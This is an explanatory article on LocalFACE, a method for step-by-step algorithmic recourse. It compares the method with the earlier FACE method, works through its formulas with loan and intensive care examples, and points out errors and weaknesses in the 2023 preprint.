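# LocalFACE: Step-by-Step Algorithmic Recourse by Edward Small, Kacper Sokol and Colleagues

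## Counterfactual explanations and the earlier method FACE

LocalFACE is a method for showing a person which changes, in which order, would reverse an unwanted decision by a machine-learning model. Small, Clark and colleagues described it in a preprint of 8 September 2023, *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, and tried it on the records of intensive care patients. The method looks for a target the model would accept, gathers known cases on the way there, and picks the best route through them. It is model-agnostic, meaning it needs the model's outputs but not its inner workings.

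Edward Small, the lead author, was a doctoral student at RMIT University in Melbourne, and the paper came out of four months he spent at the University of Bristol in 2023. Nickels (2023), in *Edward Small selected for research program at the University of Bristol*, announced the visit in March. Campbell (2023), in *RMIT PhD Student Visiting Researcher at University of Bristol*, reported its completion in October and listed the paper among its results. Raul Santos-Rodriguez hosted Small, and Kacper Sokol was one of Small's three doctoral supervisors. Both men co-wrote LocalFACE and, before it, FACE, the method it revises, so the criticisms of FACE come partly from two of its creators.

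Small, Clark and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title, which appeared online in ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology on 27 November 2025. It is 28 pages long and adds Michael Ambler as an author. Its abstract repeats the preprint's claims almost word for word but omits the name LocalFACE.

### Counterfactuals and recourse

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. An applicant earns £22,000 a year, owes £9,000 and has no vocational qualification. The model turns these facts (its "features") into a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends at 0.5 or above, and the applicant scores 0.3. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant which different facts would have led to a loan, in this case a vocational qualification, a salary of £30,000 and debts of £4,000.

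The applicant's current data point is the factual. The data point with the better salary and smaller debts, which the model accepts, is the counterfactual. Algorithmic recourse is the set of changes that lead from one to the other. The LocalFACE preprint writes the factual as $x$, the counterfactual as $x'$ and the changes as a list of $k$ steps $z_1, \dots, z_k$:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i, \qquad f(x) < T_f, \qquad f(x') \ge T_f$$

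Here $f$ is the model's score and $T_f$ is the score at which the decision flips.

Most methods set $k$ to 1, so recourse is the difference between the two points. Small and colleagues object that a single step that changes most of the features can overwhelm the person taking it and doesn't show what to do first. Our applicant, for example, would probably need the qualification before the salary. In a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, Small (2023) attributes the problem to a hidden assumption that a person can move in a straight line from where they are to a point that gets the desired prediction.

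### The closest possible world

Much of this work goes back to a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change for a better result next time. Their method looks for "the closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently. In the form that Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give it, the method searches for the point $x'$ that makes the following sum small:

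$$(f(x') - y')^2 + \lambda \, d(x, x')$$

The first term is the gap between the model's output and the wanted output $y'$, the second is the distance from the person's current position, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Wachter and colleagues suggested a distance that sums the change in each feature, scaled by how much that feature normally varies, because this favours changing only a few features.

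That sum has no term for whether anybody like $x'$ exists. The nearest point across the model's boundary may describe a combination of income, debt and age that the bank has never seen. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example that such a method might advise a severely disabled applicant for life insurance to do more sport. They also warn that classifiers tend to be less reliable where they had few training cases, especially close to the boundary. A borrower who follows the advice may therefore get the loan on the basis of an unreliable prediction, and then default.

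Their answer relies on data density, or how closely known cases cluster around a point. They draw a two-dimensional picture with four possible targets for one person. A is the closest, and B is one that the model accepts by a wide margin, but there is hardly any data around either. C and D both sit among plenty of real cases. C is nearer, but empty space separates it from the person, while a continuous band of data leads to D. They argue for D because people have been at every stage along the way, so the journey is probably possible. They are inferring where people can go from where people are, and Small concedes that density is a flawed stand-in for feasibility.

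### How FACE finds a path

FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) turns this picture into a shortest-path problem, like those a route planner solves. It was presented at a conference on AI and ethics in February 2020.

FACE treats the known cases, usually the model's training data, as the vertices (the dots) of a graph and uses edges to join cases that are close to each other. It can join every pair whose distance is at most a threshold $\epsilon$, or join each case to the $k$ cases closest to it, called its $k$ nearest neighbours. Much of the later argument about FACE depends on this choice.

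Each edge then gets a cost. Ideally this would add up a penalty for sparse data at every point along the line between the two cases. FACE approximates that by looking only at the midpoint:

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

The last factor is the length of the edge, and $\hat p$ is the estimated density. FACE allows other weighting functions, but its toy experiments use the negative logarithm. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) describes the same cost as the negative log-likelihood accumulated along the line, with each small segment weighted by its length.

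FACE can estimate density with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every known case and adds the bumps up, so the total is high where cases crowd together. It can instead estimate density from the graph, since neighbours are closer together in denser regions.

With the logarithm, an edge has a weight of about 0.7 per unit of length at a density of 0.5, and about 4.6 at a density of 0.01. FACE therefore chooses a detour of three edges of length 1 through the dense region, with a total weight of 2.1, over a direct jump of length 2 across the sparse region, with a weight of 9.2.

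FACE uses a "conditions function" to remove edges, whatever their weight, that represent changes nobody can make, such as a change of sex or a decrease in age. An applicant can also add personal limits, for instance that they will not divorce. Poyiadzi and colleagues say a counterfactual needs this knowledge to be useful, and density alone would not supply it.

FACE next lists the acceptable targets. These are the cases to which the model gives the wanted label with at least a chosen confidence, and where the surrounding density clears a second threshold. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method from 1959, then finds the path with the lowest total edge weight. It starts at the factual with a total of zero and repeatedly moves to the unvisited vertex with the lowest total, updating the totals of that vertex's neighbours. Once the algorithm has visited a vertex, its total is final, because no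 edge has a negative weight. FACE's pseudocode ensures this by asking for density estimates between 0 and 1, which keeps minus the logarithm from going below zero. The recourse is the path to the listed target with the lowest total.

In the first of two demonstrations of FACE, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a small neural network on an artificial two-dimensional data set and required targets with a confidence of at least 0.75. For each way of building the graph, they started with strict settings, which produced no counterfactual. Loosening the settings produced what they call a "good" counterfactual, and loosening them further produced a "bad" one. In the nearest-neighbour runs, for example, they went from 2 neighbours and a distance cap of 0.25 to 10 neighbours and a cap of 0.80.

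The second demonstration used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. It started from two images of a zero, set eight as the target, and joined each image to its 50 nearest neighbours. The resulting paths pass through differently shaped zeros before reaching an eight.

These two toy examples are illustrations that the reader judges by eye. Neither involves a person with a decision to reverse, and the authors left tests on real, time-varying data for future work. The examples still show how much the outcome depends on settings that someone has to choose.

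### Three objections to FACE

The LocalFACE preprint makes three criticisms of FACE, which are not equally strong: that it leaves people in sparse regions unconnected, that it needs data from every region, and that it does not itself find feasible counterfactuals.

FACE limits each step to a threshold distance $\epsilon$, so it finds no path for a person in a sparse region who has no known case within that distance. Small and colleagues note that these people are likely to belong to underrepresented groups. Raising $\epsilon$ connects more people but estimates the best route less accurately, while lowering it can break the recourse into an enormous number of steps.

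The complaint is plainly right for a graph built with a distance threshold. It is weaker for a nearest-neighbour graph, which gives everybody $k$ neighbours however far away they are. An isolated applicant would then have a path with a high total weight, though small clusters can still be cut off from the rest. In practice the two kinds of graph may differ less than this suggests, since FACE's own nearest-neighbour runs on the toy data also had a distance cap.

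Independent measurements suggest that the problem is large. Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023) ran FACE on three public data sets in *Simple Steps to Success*, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2024. Credit Card Default and Give Me Some Credit concern borrowers, and UCI Adult concerns whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used the distance-threshold graph with a threshold of 3 on scaled data, as FACE's developers advised using that graph. The table gives the share of rejected people for whom FACE found a path, with the average number of steps in brackets.

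| Data set | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Default | 54% (2.2) | 51% (1.6) | 45% (2.1) |
| UCI Adult | 63% (1.9) | 63% (1.7) | 64% (1.8) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98% (1.1) | 96% (1.0) | 93% (1.0) |

So FACE failed for between a third and just over half of the people in the first two data sets. The figures for Give Me Some Credit are much better, but the numbers in brackets show that nearly all of those paths consist of one step, the single jump that FACE was meant to replace. When Hamer and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1, success in some tasks fell as low as zero. They report that a suitable threshold differs for every task and is hard to find, since one that is too small breaks the graph into disconnected pieces and one that is too large makes every path trivial.

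Hamer and colleagues were promoting a rival method, StEP, which found a path for 89 to 100% of people. Their results also partly favour FACE: when it did find a target, the target lay close to the person's starting point. The success rates fit the claim that FACE overlooks people in sparse regions, but they don't show which people were left without a path. A person in a crowded region with no connection to the accepted cases would also count as a failure.

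A second study, *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022), tested the nearest-neighbour version with 50 neighbours per case and a distance threshold of 1.0. With a neural network as the model, FACE found recourse for 15% of people on Adult and 24% on Give Me Some Credit. Among the people whom the model scored lowest, the figures were 0% and 20%. Nearest-neighbour graphs may still help, because this test kept the distance threshold and used only a tenth of the data to save memory, which thins out every region. De Toni and colleagues also scaled the features differently, so their threshold is not directly comparable with Hamer and colleagues'. Together, the two studies show how unstable FACE is. On Give Me Some Credit, with a neural network in both cases, its success rate was 93% under one set of choices and 24% under another.

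**Access to the whole data set.** Small and colleagues argue that FACE needs data spanning the entire space because the regions a path will cross aren't known in advance. As written, the algorithm does compare every pair of cases and check every case as a possible target. Poyiadzi and colleagues allow for a smaller sample, either random or chosen to be representative, with some loss of accuracy, and De Toni and colleagues ran FACE on 10% of the records in their test. But the sample still has to come from all over the data, including regions that have nothing to do with the applicant, so a milder objection remains, about the breadth of the data more than the amount.

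According to Small and colleagues, FACE is not designed to find feasible counterfactuals and only uncovers a path to a given counterfactual in the data set. This is hard to reconcile with the FACE paper, which lists the feasibility of the counterfactual point as its first objective. The user supplies the desired label and the two thresholds but does not have to supply a target. FACE collects every case that meets these criteria, and its shortest-path search selects which one the person should aim for.

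A narrower version of the complaint does hold. FACE can choose only among cases already in its data, so it cannot suggest a counterfactual if no accepted case clears the thresholds or none is connected to the applicant. Unlike LocalFACE's search, it cannot propose a new point near the known ones.

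## How LocalFACE finds a target and builds a path

LocalFACE picks a target and builds a path to it in three stages, whereas FACE does both in a single search over a graph of all the data. The "explore" stage finds a counterfactual, the "exploit" stage collects known cases between the person and that counterfactual, and the "enhance" stage finds the shortest route through them. Some of the formulas and pseudocode in the 2023 preprint contain slips, which Small and colleagues may have corrected in the 2025 journal version.

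### Explore: finding a target

The explore stage needs the person's data point, access to the model's scores, and a k-d tree of the known cases. A k-d tree is an index that finds a point's nearest neighbours without measuring the distance to every case. The user sets $T_f$, the score that the target must reach.

From its current position $x_t$, the search looks up the $k$ nearest known cases and rates each one:

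$$\text{rating}(x_i) = \frac{f(x_i)}{1 + \lVert x_i - x_t \rVert}$$

A case gets a high rating if the model scores it highly and it is close by. If $x^*$ is the case with the highest rating, the search moves to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{(x^* - x_t) + b_t}{2}$$

where $b_t$, the "momentum", is the average of the last $m$ steps. It keeps the search from swerving at every small change in the scores. In place of $x^*$ the preprint prints the maximum rating itself, which is a single number, and subtracting a position from a number makes no sense. The formula works only if "max" means the case that attains the maximum.

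Suppose the loan applicant is at (0, 0), where the first coordinate is extra salary and the second is debt paid off, both in units of £4,000. The bank lends at a score of 0.5, but the search has to reach 0.75 to leave a safe margin. Three known cases are nearby.

| Known case | Difference from the applicant | Model's score | Distance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | £4,000 more salary | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
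| (0, 2) | £8,000 less debt | 0.9 | 2 | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 0) | £2,000 more salary | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The case at (0, 2) has the highest rating although it is the farthest away. There are no earlier steps, so the momentum is zero and the search moves halfway, to (0, 1). Say the model scores this point at 0.6, which is too low. From there (0, 2) has the highest rating again, now 0.45. The direction to it is (0, 1) and the momentum is also (0, 1), so the search moves by half their sum, to (0, 2). The score there is 0.9, so the search stops. The applicant's target is to owe £8,000 less.

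Here the search stops on a known case, but it will more often stop between cases, so LocalFACE can propose a target that isn't in the data.

The ratings depend on the units. In pounds, the three distances become 4,000, 8,000 and 2,000. The 1 in the denominator then hardly matters, and (0.5, 0) gets the highest rating despite having the lowest score. So whoever scales the features partly decides which target the person gets.

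The search can also get stuck. Suppose it settles beside a case with a score of 0.6, whose rating is then also about 0.6. An accepted case with a score of 0.9 would have a higher rating only if it were less than 0.5 away, so if none is that close, the search doesn't move. The pseudocode deletes each new position from the data, apparently as a safeguard, but the new position usually isn't a known case, so there is nothing to delete. Deleting $x^*$ instead would work, and is probably what was intended. The search would then have to end eventually, though perhaps by running out of cases.

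The momentum calculation also has two minor errors. The printed formula for the average sums $m+1$ steps but divides by $m$. In the first few iterations, the pseudocode averages the differences between successive steps, which measures changes in the search's direction or speed rather than the direction itself. Both are easy to fix because Small and colleagues describe the momentum in words as the average direction of recent steps.

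### How far the search may leave the data

Small and colleagues say their search maximises the likelihood that a path to the target exists, but the formula has no density term. A separate condition ties the search to the data by requiring every point on the line from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ to lie within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a known case.

LocalFACE's explore stage has a weaker requirement for targets than FACE's density threshold, because one unusual borrower is enough to justify a target nearby.

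The preprint's only theorem turns the tolerance into a check on angles. Draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the start of the step, $x_1$, and another around a known case, $x_2$, at a distance $d$ of up to $2\epsilon$. The step has to end inside the second ball. It is safe if the line enters the second ball before it leaves the first. The theorem looks at the angle at $x_1$ between the step and the straight line to $x_2$, and requires

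$$\cos(\text{angle}) \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{\epsilon}\right)$$

One line of the proof is wrong. The surfaces of the two balls cross on a plane halfway between the centres, at a distance of $d/2$ from $x_1$. The cap that this plane cuts off the first ball therefore has a height of $\epsilon - d/2$, but the preprint puts it at $(\epsilon - d)/2$. With the right height, a sufficient condition is

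$$\cos(\text{angle}) \ge \frac{d}{2\epsilon}$$

The printed bound is exactly one half higher, so it is safe but stricter than it needs to be. At $d = \epsilon$ it allows no deviation from the straight line, although up to 60 degrees would be safe. When $d$ is between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, it requires a cosine above 1, which is impossible. It therefore rules out even a step straight to $x_2$, even though every point on that line is within $\epsilon$ of one of its ends.

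The printed condition can hold only when $d$ is at most $\epsilon$. No angle check is needed in that case, because the start and end of the step are both inside the second ball, and so is everything between them.

The preprint also offers a shortcut, but it can accept unsafe steps. When $d/\epsilon$ is at most $\pi - 1$, or about 2.14, which includes every case the theorem covers, the shortcut only checks that the step ends inside the second ball. For example, with $\epsilon = 1$, $x_1$ at (0, 0) and $x_2$ at (1.9, 0), a step that ends at (1.9, 1) passes the check. But the line leaves the first ball about 1.12 from $x_2$, outside the tolerance. The shortcut is valid only up to $d = \sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, or about $1.41\epsilon$.

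Even a corrected theorem would leave gaps. After the first step, the search is usually at a point between known cases, so a position within $\epsilon$ of that point isn't necessarily within $\epsilon$ of a real person. The pseudocode for this stage also omits the check, with no $\epsilon$ among its inputs and no instructions for handling a step that fails.

Because of the tolerance, LocalFACE also shares some of FACE's trouble with isolated people. If the nearest known case is more than $2\epsilon$ from the applicant, the balls of radius $\epsilon$ around them don't touch, so no permitted step connects the two.

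### Exploit: collecting cases on the way

Once there is a target $x'$, LocalFACE discards the route that led the search there and starts again from the applicant. A user who already has a target in mind can skip the explore stage and begin here. The exploit stage builds a graph whose vertices are known cases, adding them one at a time. From the latest vertex $v_t$, it rates each nearby case $x_i$ by

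$$\frac{1 + \cos\theta_i}{2} \cdot \mathcal{D}(v_t, x_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the direction to that case and the direction to the target. The first factor is 1 for a case straight ahead, one half for a case directly to the side, and 0 for a case directly behind. The second factor, $\mathcal{D}$, is the average density along the line to the case, which LocalFACE estimates from evenly spaced samples. FACE samples only the midpoint, so it can miss a gap elsewhere on the line. The case with the highest rating becomes the next vertex.

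Suppose the applicant's target is at (4, 0), a salary £16,000 higher with the same debt. A known case at (1, 0) lies straight ahead, but the average density on the way there is only 0.2, so its rating is 0.20. Another case at (1, 1) is 45 degrees off course, which gives a first factor of about 0.85. The density on the way there is 0.5, so its rating is about 0.43, and LocalFACE chooses this case instead.

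This route shows the method's strength, since it reflects the fact that people who earn more tend to owe less. But the target has the applicant's old level of debt, so they would pay off £4,000 and later borrow it again. This is a weakness of the method, because the rating doesn't penalise steps that the person will have to undo.

Density can also outweigh direction. A case 120 degrees off course has a first factor of 0.25, so it rates higher than a case straight ahead if the density on the way to it is more than four times as high. The rating doesn't include the distance to a case, so this stage may take many small steps between nearly identical people. This stage also doesn't use the model, so a step may lower the applicant's score or take them past the bank's threshold well before the path ends.

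The loop stops only when the latest vertex is the target. But every new vertex comes from the known cases, and a target from the explore stage usually isn't one of them, in which case the loop as printed would never reach it. A working program has to add the target to the data, and even then the loop reaches the target only if it is among the nearest neighbours and gets the highest rating.

### Which cases to join

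After a vertex is added, the exploit stage checks which earlier vertices can be joined to it. The printed loop condition is $i > t$ with $i$ starting at 0, so the loop would never run; the condition should be $i < t$. FACE sets a distance limit, but Small and colleagues argue that distance is "fundamentally irrelevant" as long as the space in between is traversable. They instead offer two rules based on a density threshold $T_p$.

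The strict rule joins two vertices if the density exceeds $T_p$ at every point on the line between them, and the edge's weight is its length:

$$w_{ij} = \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert$$

The average rule asks only that the average density exceed $T_p$, and includes that average in the weight:

$$w_{ij} = \mathcal{D}_{ij} \, \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert$$

Edges that fail get a weight of zero. As in FACE, this must mean that there is no edge, because otherwise the forbidden edges would add nothing to a path's length in a shortest-path search.

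If four samples along a line give densities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.5, the average is 0.38. With a threshold of 0.3, the average rule allows the edge despite the low-density sample, but the strict rule does not.

The strict rule can exclude the people LocalFACE is meant to help. Every line from the applicant starts at the applicant's own data point, so if the density there is below $T_p$, the applicant gets no edges. Replacing a distance limit with a density limit therefore doesn't by itself connect people in sparse regions. The average rule can connect them if the line soon reaches a denser region.

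Neither rule ensures that the graph is connected. The exploit stage picks the best available case, even if the density on the way to it is too low for an edge. The explore stage doesn't prevent this, because it tests distance from known cases, not density. A series of isolated cases could satisfy the tolerance $\epsilon$ all the way to a target and still fail $T_p$ at every link.

### Enhance: finding the shortest route

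The last stage, enhance, runs Dijkstra's algorithm on this small graph, as FACE does on its large one, and returns the path from the applicant to the target. All the vertices come from the exploit stage, so in practice the enhance stage looks for shortcuts between them.

Small and colleagues say that breadth-first search, depth-first search and A* would also work, but these methods can return different paths. Breadth-first search finds the path with the fewest steps and ignores the weights, while depth-first search returns the first path it finds. Of the three, only A* finds the same minimum as Dijkstra's algorithm, provided its estimate of the remaining weight is never too high.

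A more serious problem with the average rule is that it favours sparser edges over denser ones of the same length, because it multiplies length by density and the search minimises the result. For two permitted edges of length 2 with average densities of 0.5 and 0.2, the weights are 1.0 and 0.4, so the search prefers the sparser edge. FACE's negative logarithm gives weights of about 1.4 and 3.2, so its search prefers the denser one.

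In the loan example, this can undo the exploit stage. Suppose the stage went from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then straight to the target at (4, 0), with a density of 0.5 throughout. The direct line from the applicant to the target has a density of 0.2. If $T_p$ is below 0.2, all three edges are allowed, and the total weights are as follows.

| Weighting | Via (1, 1) | Direct | Chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|
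| LocalFACE, strict rule | 4.58 | 4.00 | Direct |
| LocalFACE, average rule | 2.29 | 0.80 | Direct |
| FACE, negative logarithm | 3.17 | 6.44 | Via (1, 1) |

The exploit stage found the denser detour, and the enhance stage discarded it. If $T_p$ is between 0.2 and 0.5, the direct edge disappears and LocalFACE takes the detour under either rule. So only the threshold keeps the final path in dense regions, and the preprint gives no method for choosing the threshold's value.

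The strict rule doesn't favour sparse edges, but density has no effect once an edge passes the threshold. A straight line is always the shortest route, so the path is one big step whenever the line from the applicant to the target passes. Small and colleagues object to this kind of recourse in other methods. They mention that users can tune the distances or limit how many features change, but neither edge rule includes such a limit.

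A difference in notation may explain the average rule. Poyiadzi and colleagues also write the weight as $f_p$ times length, but their $f_p$ is a function of the density that, in their experiments, falls as the density rises. In the LocalFACE preprint, $f_p$ is the density itself, so the weight rises with density instead. One simple fix is to divide the length by the average density, which gives about 9.2 for the detour and 20 for the direct line.

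### What a local search can miss

The explore and exploit stages are both greedy, which means they take the best option at each step without planning ahead. The preprint has no proof that either search ends, or that the final path is the best one in the full data. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees a path with the lowest total weight, but only among the cases the exploit stage collected.

LocalFACE can miss a better path at two stages. The explore stage takes the first point that reaches the required score, whereas FACE compares every qualifying case by the weight of the path to it. The exploit stage then builds only one chain of cases. If the data form a horseshoe, with the applicant at one tip and the target at the other, the dense route initially leads away from the target. Cases along it get a low alignment factor, so the chain may start across the gap instead, and the enhance stage cannot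 recover cases that were never in the graph. Small and colleagues show LocalFACE finding a dense route through a similarly curved data set, two interlocking crescents known as "two moons", but one example is not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

In return, LocalFACE builds a much smaller graph than FACE. De Toni and colleagues point out that the version of FACE in CARLA, a software library for comparing recourse methods, needs memory that grows with the square of the number of cases. For 10,000 cases, that means a table of 100 million entries. If LocalFACE's exploit stage adds 20 vertices to the applicant's own, there are at most 210 edges to consider. The smaller graph matters most when people have their own view of what is difficult because, as Poyiadzi and colleagues explain, someone who counts a change of job as twice as difficult as a change of marital status needs an entirely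 new FACE graph.

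## The intensive care test and the claim of actionable paths

Small and colleagues tested LocalFACE on the decision to discharge a patient from intensive care, which is the only test on real data in the 2023 preprint. Leaving too early or too late can harm the patient, and doctors have to weigh many measurements at once. Clinicians, not patients, would act on the paths.

### The records and the model

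The model was an existing random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its data came from 1,870 patients at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and 7,592 in MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston hospital. Each record has 22 features: 18 physiological ones, such as temperature and breathing rate, plus age, sex, body mass index and time since admission.

The records describe patients at "callout", the moment when clinicians declared them ready to leave. The label is "ready" if the patient then left hospital alive without returning to intensive care, and "not ready" otherwise. The not-ready group was too small, so the researchers added records from earlier in those patients' stays. This gave 16,749 data points from 9,462 patients. The researchers trained the forest on 13,943 of these points and kept 2,806 for testing.

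Small and colleagues call these 2,806 test cases "patients", but some people probably appear more than once. They don't say whether they kept each person's records together when they split the data. If they didn't, the training set may contain near-copies of test cases, which would inflate the forest's measured accuracy.

LocalFACE searched the 50 nearest records at each step. The preprint gives this as 0.28% of the training data, although 50 out of 13,943 is 0.36%. Sex had to stay the same, while age could vary by about 25 years and length of stay by about 11.7 days. These limits keep the records on a path roughly comparable, as Small and colleagues intended, but they don't make the steps actionable, because a step could still require a patient to become 20 years younger. Body mass index isn't restricted.

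### Which results concern LocalFACE

Most of the reported figures measure the random forest rather than LocalFACE. Over 100 random splits of the data, the forest's area under the curve averaged 0.8814, which means it scores a randomly chosen ready record higher than a randomly chosen not-ready one about 88% of the time. At a cut-off that correctly rejects 70% of not-ready records, it correctly accepts about 90% of ready ones.

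Only two overall results concern LocalFACE itself. It took an average of 0.453 seconds per case on a laptop processor, and it found a path for every test case. That speed would suit bedside use.

The success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how strict the settings were, and the preprint doesn't report the tolerance $\epsilon$, the density threshold $T_p$ or the edge rule for this test. A high rate can also come from trivial one-step paths, as FACE's did on Give Me Some Credit. The forest also already classified many of the 2,806 cases as ready. For those, the search either stops at once or has to run in reverse, and the preprint doesn't specify which counted as a success.

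### Three patients

The main evidence for the quality of the paths is a set of examples. The table gives the three that Small and colleagues discuss most fully.

| Case | Forest's prediction | Label | Main changes along the path | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True negative | Not ready | Not ready | Lower temperature and bicarbonate, off the ventilator | 1.69% |
| False negative | Not ready | Ready | Off the ventilator, slower breathing, shorter stay | 1.27% |
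| False positive | Ready | Not ready | Reduced consciousness, lower potassium | 5.18% |

The shares correspond to about 236, 177 and 722 records.

The true-negative patient had a high temperature and a very low readiness score. Small and colleagues call the path "both actionable and clinically meaningful", and most of it looks sensible. But the 18 physiological features come from an existing discharge checklist, under which a patient who meets every criterion for four hours can safely leave. Any path towards ready patients will tend to move these readings in the right direction. A clinician with the checklist already knows that the temperature should come down to 37.5°C, so LocalFACE's possible contribution is the order of the changes. The path's reduction in bicarbonate doesn't come from the checklist, which sets only a minimum for it.

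The preprint's graphs show only the four features that change most for each patient. Every intermediate step is another patient's record, so most of the other measurements probably change a little too. FACE has the same problem. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that FACE changed 55.68 features on average, against 2.37 for its own proposed method, and describes FACE as practically unusable as a clinical aid. LocalFACE wasn't in that comparison, and the intensive care data have only 22 features to change. Still, Small and colleagues object to single steps that alter most features, and each of their own steps may do the same.

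The false negative is one of 107 in the test set (3.8%). A consultant judged this patient ready, and the discharge went well. Small and colleagues write that the patient appears to be in respiratory failure and that the path might lead the clinician to reconsider. But LocalFACE shows which changes would make the forest predict readiness, even when the forest is wrong. Here the clinician was right, so reconsidering could have delayed a successful discharge.

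Small and colleagues ran the method in reverse for the false positive, one of 433 (15.4%), to see how the patient would have to deteriorate before the forest changed its prediction. The path is long, which suggests to them that the patient is far from the boundary, among many ready patients. This is a reasonable way to check how firm a prediction is, though it isn't recourse.

Small and colleagues describe false positives as disagreements between the forest and the clinician, but the labels don't support that for every case. If a not-ready record dates from callout, clinicians had declared the patient ready, and the patient then died or had to return. In such a case, the forest made the same mistake as the clinicians. The description fits only records from earlier in a stay. For another false positive, in the preprint's appendix, Small and colleagues themselves think the patient probably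 deteriorated unexpectedly after discharge.

### A shorter past and a return to the ventilator

Two steps on the false negative's path are awkward for a method that promises actionable recourse. One is the shorter stay, since nobody can undo days already spent in intensive care. Small and colleagues accept this but think the step could still help a clinician reflect. If the patient would have counted as ready on day 3, perhaps the long stay shouldn't count against them now. That is a fair use of the path, but it offers a clue to how the forest treats long stays, not an action anyone can take. A rule that the length of stay can't fall would have removed the step.

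The other is at step 6, where the patient briefly goes back on the ventilator and the readiness score drops. Small and colleagues reply that this is not uncommon after weaning, and cite a 1994 study of patients whose breathing tubes came out unplanned. But a treatment plan should not include a complication just because it is not uncommon. The step probably appears because the exploit stage does not use the forest's score, so a neighbour who is on a ventilator can become part of the path.

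Both replies defend the path as a description of patients. To be actionable, it must also be a path that a clinician could follow.

### Can density show what is feasible?

Density can capture some useful knowledge about the order in which changes should happen. Suppose the data contain many unconscious patients on ventilators, many conscious patients on ventilators, and many conscious patients breathing unaided, but hardly any unconscious patients breathing unaided. On a path through the dense regions, the patient has to regain consciousness before coming off the ventilator, although nobody has programmed that rule.

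In his October 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Small writes that the method kept patients on mechanical breathing until other vital signs, such as consciousness, had improved and stabilised. The preprint has no count of how often this happened, and the return to the ventilator at step 6 suggests that the method doesn't always follow this order.

More broadly, Small and colleagues make the practical argument that a causal model, which specifies which features affect which others, can be "prohibitively difficult to construct", whereas counterfactual methods can weakly capture some of the same relationships from data. Hamer and colleagues likewise think it is often unrealistic to expect the knowledge that causal and cost-based methods need.

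However, LocalFACE's edges have no direction, so if the path from unconscious to conscious to breathing unaided is good, the reverse path is equally good and has the same total weight. Real changes are often easier in one direction than the other. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues give the example of spending money being easier than saving it in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022).

A deeper difficulty is that neighbouring records usually belong to different people. Finding patients at every stage between two conditions doesn't show that any one patient moved from one to the other. The labelling makes this worse because, as the preprint describes it, the not-ready records come only from patients who died or returned to intensive care, and the ready records only from patients who did well. No patient would then have records under both labels, so a path from a not-ready record to a ready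 one would have to switch from people who did badly to people who did well. Their outcomes may have differed because of something the 22 features don't include.

Vital signs are also largely the results of treatment. Small and colleagues acknowledge that organ support, medication and other interventions affect them, and that they didn't have this information. Two features, the state of the airway and the concentration of oxygen the patient breathes, do partly reflect treatment. For the other features, a path gives a target reading but no way to reach it. Suppose a patient has a fever from an infection. An antibiotic might cure the infection, while paracetamol might only lower the temperature. If both lead to the same readings, the forest gives the same score, but a patient whose infection is cured is more ready to leave than one whose temperature has only been lowered.

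Small suggests in the same summary that further research use time series or causal models to make up for density's flaws. Later simulations by De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, support the point about time. Recourse held up better against trends in the data when their method took time into account, though they assumed the method had an estimate of how the data would change.

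### What causal knowledge would add

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish feasible changes, which the person can carry out, from plausible counterfactuals, which are realistic. Density doesn't separate the two. A higher credit score is plausible for an applicant who resembles many people with higher scores, but the applicant can change the score only indirectly, through things such as salary or savings. By that standard, potassium and breathing rate are mostly like credit scores, while clinicians can take a patient off a ventilator. In a later survey, Karimi and colleagues class FACE's use of real cases as a plausibility constraint.

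Their main example shows what a causal model contributes. A bank lends if an applicant's salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If nothing else changes, a raise has to be $25,000 to make up the difference. But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to savings, and the total is

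$$85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$$

LocalFACE might well find this target, because people who earn more tend to have more savings. But it would present the salary and the savings as two separate changes, without showing that the raise produces the savings and not the other way round.

Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For 50 rejected applicants, the actions from earlier methods required on average 39% more effort than theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures are only as reliable as the causal equations behind them, which the researchers fitted to the data themselves.

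That is the weak point of the causal position. The survey accepts that observational data alone can't identify the true causal model, and it cites a proof that recourse can't be guaranteed without full knowledge of the causal relations. Nobody has that knowledge in intensive care. But a causal method at least makes its assumptions explicit, so a clinician can dispute them.

Some methods add part of this knowledge. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines density with firm rules, such as that age can't fall and that a higher level of education requires a higher age. On the Adult income data, 32% of FACE's counterfactuals satisfied the age rule, compared with 75% of FCx's. On Folktables, a larger set of US census data, the figures were 4% and 91%.

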